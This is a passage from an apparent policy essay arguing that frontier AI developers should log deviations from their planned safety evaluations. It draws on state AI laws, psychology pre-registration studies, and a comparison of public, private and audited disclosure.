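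The Code lets a developer deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. As a compromise, a disclosure rule could similarly require the material deviations at launch and the rest of the log three weeks later. A developer that has no time to list the material deviations has probably not had time to consider how they affect its conclusion.

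**Lawsuits.** The state AI laws themselves create little risk of private lawsuits, though a company's lawyers may worry that every entry will be treated as an admission of wrongdoing. Only each state's attorney general can enforce the laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California legislators cut their state's maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for good-faith statements, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

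But the New York law also doesn't affect people's rights under other laws. Someone harmed by a model, or a shareholder who lost money, might still sue and use the log as evidence. The log could also help the developer, because a dated entry with a sensible reason is a better defence than a manager's memory two years later. Legislators could reduce the risk further by punishing concealment of a deviation and ruling out penalties based on disclosure alone.

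If two developers cancel the same test and only one says so, the candid one gets the bad headlines. This is a good objection to relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one to a requirement, which would make both developers report.

A related flaw in the existing state laws is that a developer breaks them if it fails to follow its own framework, so a more detailed framework creates more ways to break them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes sample language under which a developer runs light tests at several points, such as whenever effective training compute doubles and after each phase of post-training. A developer that missed one of these tests would risk a penalty if it had adopted this wording, but might not if it had promised only "regular testing".

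A log requirement would have the same flaw if developers could write their plans as they liked, because a developer with a vague plan would have few deviations to log. Any requirement should therefore state what a plan must specify at a minimum, such as the model versions, tests, main metrics, number of runs and alarm levels.

### Would the logs become a formality?

Pre-registration in psychology is a useful test of this worry because researchers can compare many public plans with the finished papers, and the results are discouraging.

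*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies from papers that earned a pre-registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two studies followed their plans without deviation. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations, 15 disclosed some, and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample sizes, rules for excluding data and statistical analyses, all of which have close equivalents in AI testing.

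These were early attempts, and some authors may not have known how to report a change. But *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems in a much larger sample of 300 studies. Undisclosed deviations were frequent, and many plans lacked important methodological details. More comprehensive templates generally produced more usable plans, which supports setting minimum requirements for AI evaluation plans.

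It is also unclear how much pre-registration has improved the results themselves. Vaccaro cites early evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if researchers had less room to select results. However, in *Preregistration in practice* (2024), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. They did not find smaller effects or fewer positive results among the pre-registered studies, though these tended to have larger samples.

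This evidence, together with the undeclared changes that COMPare found in medical trials, suggests that a disclosure rule will often fail if nobody checks compliance. Disclosure may still be useful. Claesen and colleagues could find the hidden deviations only because the plans were public, and a reader who doubts one of those studies can also compare its plan with the published paper.

Checking would also be easier for frontier AI than for psychology. Only a few companies release frontier models, so an auditor could examine every major evaluation instead of a sample. Computer logs record which runs took place, whereas a psychologist may have only a lab notebook. A company that hides a deviation could also be fined, while most psychologists risk embarrassment at worst. A determined company might still hide some tests, so auditors would need access to the computing logs as well as the deviation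 log.

Guidance from psychology can help make the entries useful. In *Best Laid Plans* (2024), Willroth and Atherton offer a standard template for reporting deviations, developed partly from a survey of 34 researchers. Researchers use it to record the original wording alongside a description of the change, the reason for it, its timing and its likely effect on how readers should interpret the study. An AI developer could copy most of this template unchanged.

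Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, concentrates on whether a deviation was justified. He discusses five situations:

- unforeseen events
- errors in the plan
- information missing from the plan
- untested assumptions that turn out to be false
- evidence against a background hypothesis on which the test relied

Lakens asks how a change affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, meaning how likely the test was to expose a false claim. A change can improve one and weaken the other. In the worked example, the invented developer replaced its lenient grader after seeing an alarming score. This made the score more valid, but it also gave the team a chance to choose a grader that lowered the score. The blind expert review kept most of the gain in validity and restored much of the severity.

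Under this approach, an evaluation with many logged deviations can be better than one in which the team followed a bad plan to the end. If regulators treated a low number of logged deviations as good, they would encourage teams to stick to bad plans or hide their deviations.

### Public, private or voluntary

| | Public log | Private log open to auditors | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
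| Who can check it | Anyone, but few can rerun the tests | A few experts, who may have the records and the model | Anyone, but only what the developer chose to include |
| Risk of revealing hazards | Highest | Low, if the auditor's security is good | Depends on the developer |
| Effect on candour | May encourage vague entries | Fewer reasons to be vague | Open developers may look worse than silent ones |
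| Main weakness | Too little detail to be useful | The public must trust the auditor | Silence could mean that nothing changed or that the developer hid it |

Voluntary disclosure is the least burdensome option and has already produced some good examples, including Anthropic's side-by-side scores on two versions of the virology questions. It also lets developers try different formats before a law fixes one. Competition could in theory spread the practice, but only if readers can tell that a log is complete, which requires a registered plan or an audit. Developers with little to hide would then publish complete logs, and readers would become suspicious of the rest.

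A fully public log lets outsiders find mistakes that the developer and its auditor both missed. But a company's lawyers and communications staff will edit entries more carefully when more people will read them, and the most important entries may be too hazardous to publish.

A private log avoids many of these problems because testers can name the task, describe the exploit and admit that a decision was rushed, but the public may learn nothing from it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators amended the bill so that developers don't have to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers now send the state confidential summaries instead, which are exempt from California's public records law. If deviation logs were handled the same way, readers of a system card would know no more than they do today.

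Combining public disclosure with a confidential audit would work better than either alone. The developer would publish its material deviations with the safety conclusion and give the full log only to an auditor. The auditor would publicly state how many entries the log contains, how many the developer marked as material, and whether the auditor agrees with those classifications. This would be enough for most readers and would reveal little that the developer wants to keep secret.

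The auditor must be free to disagree in public. The Code requires a developer's disclosure policy to say that the developer can't delay or block publication of findings by outside researchers who examine a model after its release for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A similar limit for auditors would protect a developer's urgent secrets without giving the developer a veto.

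Part of this system could begin without new legislation. If a developer promised in its safety framework to keep a deviation log and publish the material entries, failing to do so would violate the California and New York laws. From 2028, Illinois auditors would also have to check whether the developer had kept its promise. New York's regulator can also consider additional reporting requirements in its rulemaking, including for "sharing plans and protocols".

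A promise of this kind would still be voluntary, and the companies least willing to disclose would be the least likely to make it. That is the main reason to require a log from every large developer. The first such rule could cover only reassuring conclusions about catastrophic risks, where an undisclosed change can do the most harm and there are few enough evaluations for auditors to check them all. Few auditors have experience with this work yet. MultiState estimated that Illinois's 2028 start date gave the field about a year and a half to train them.
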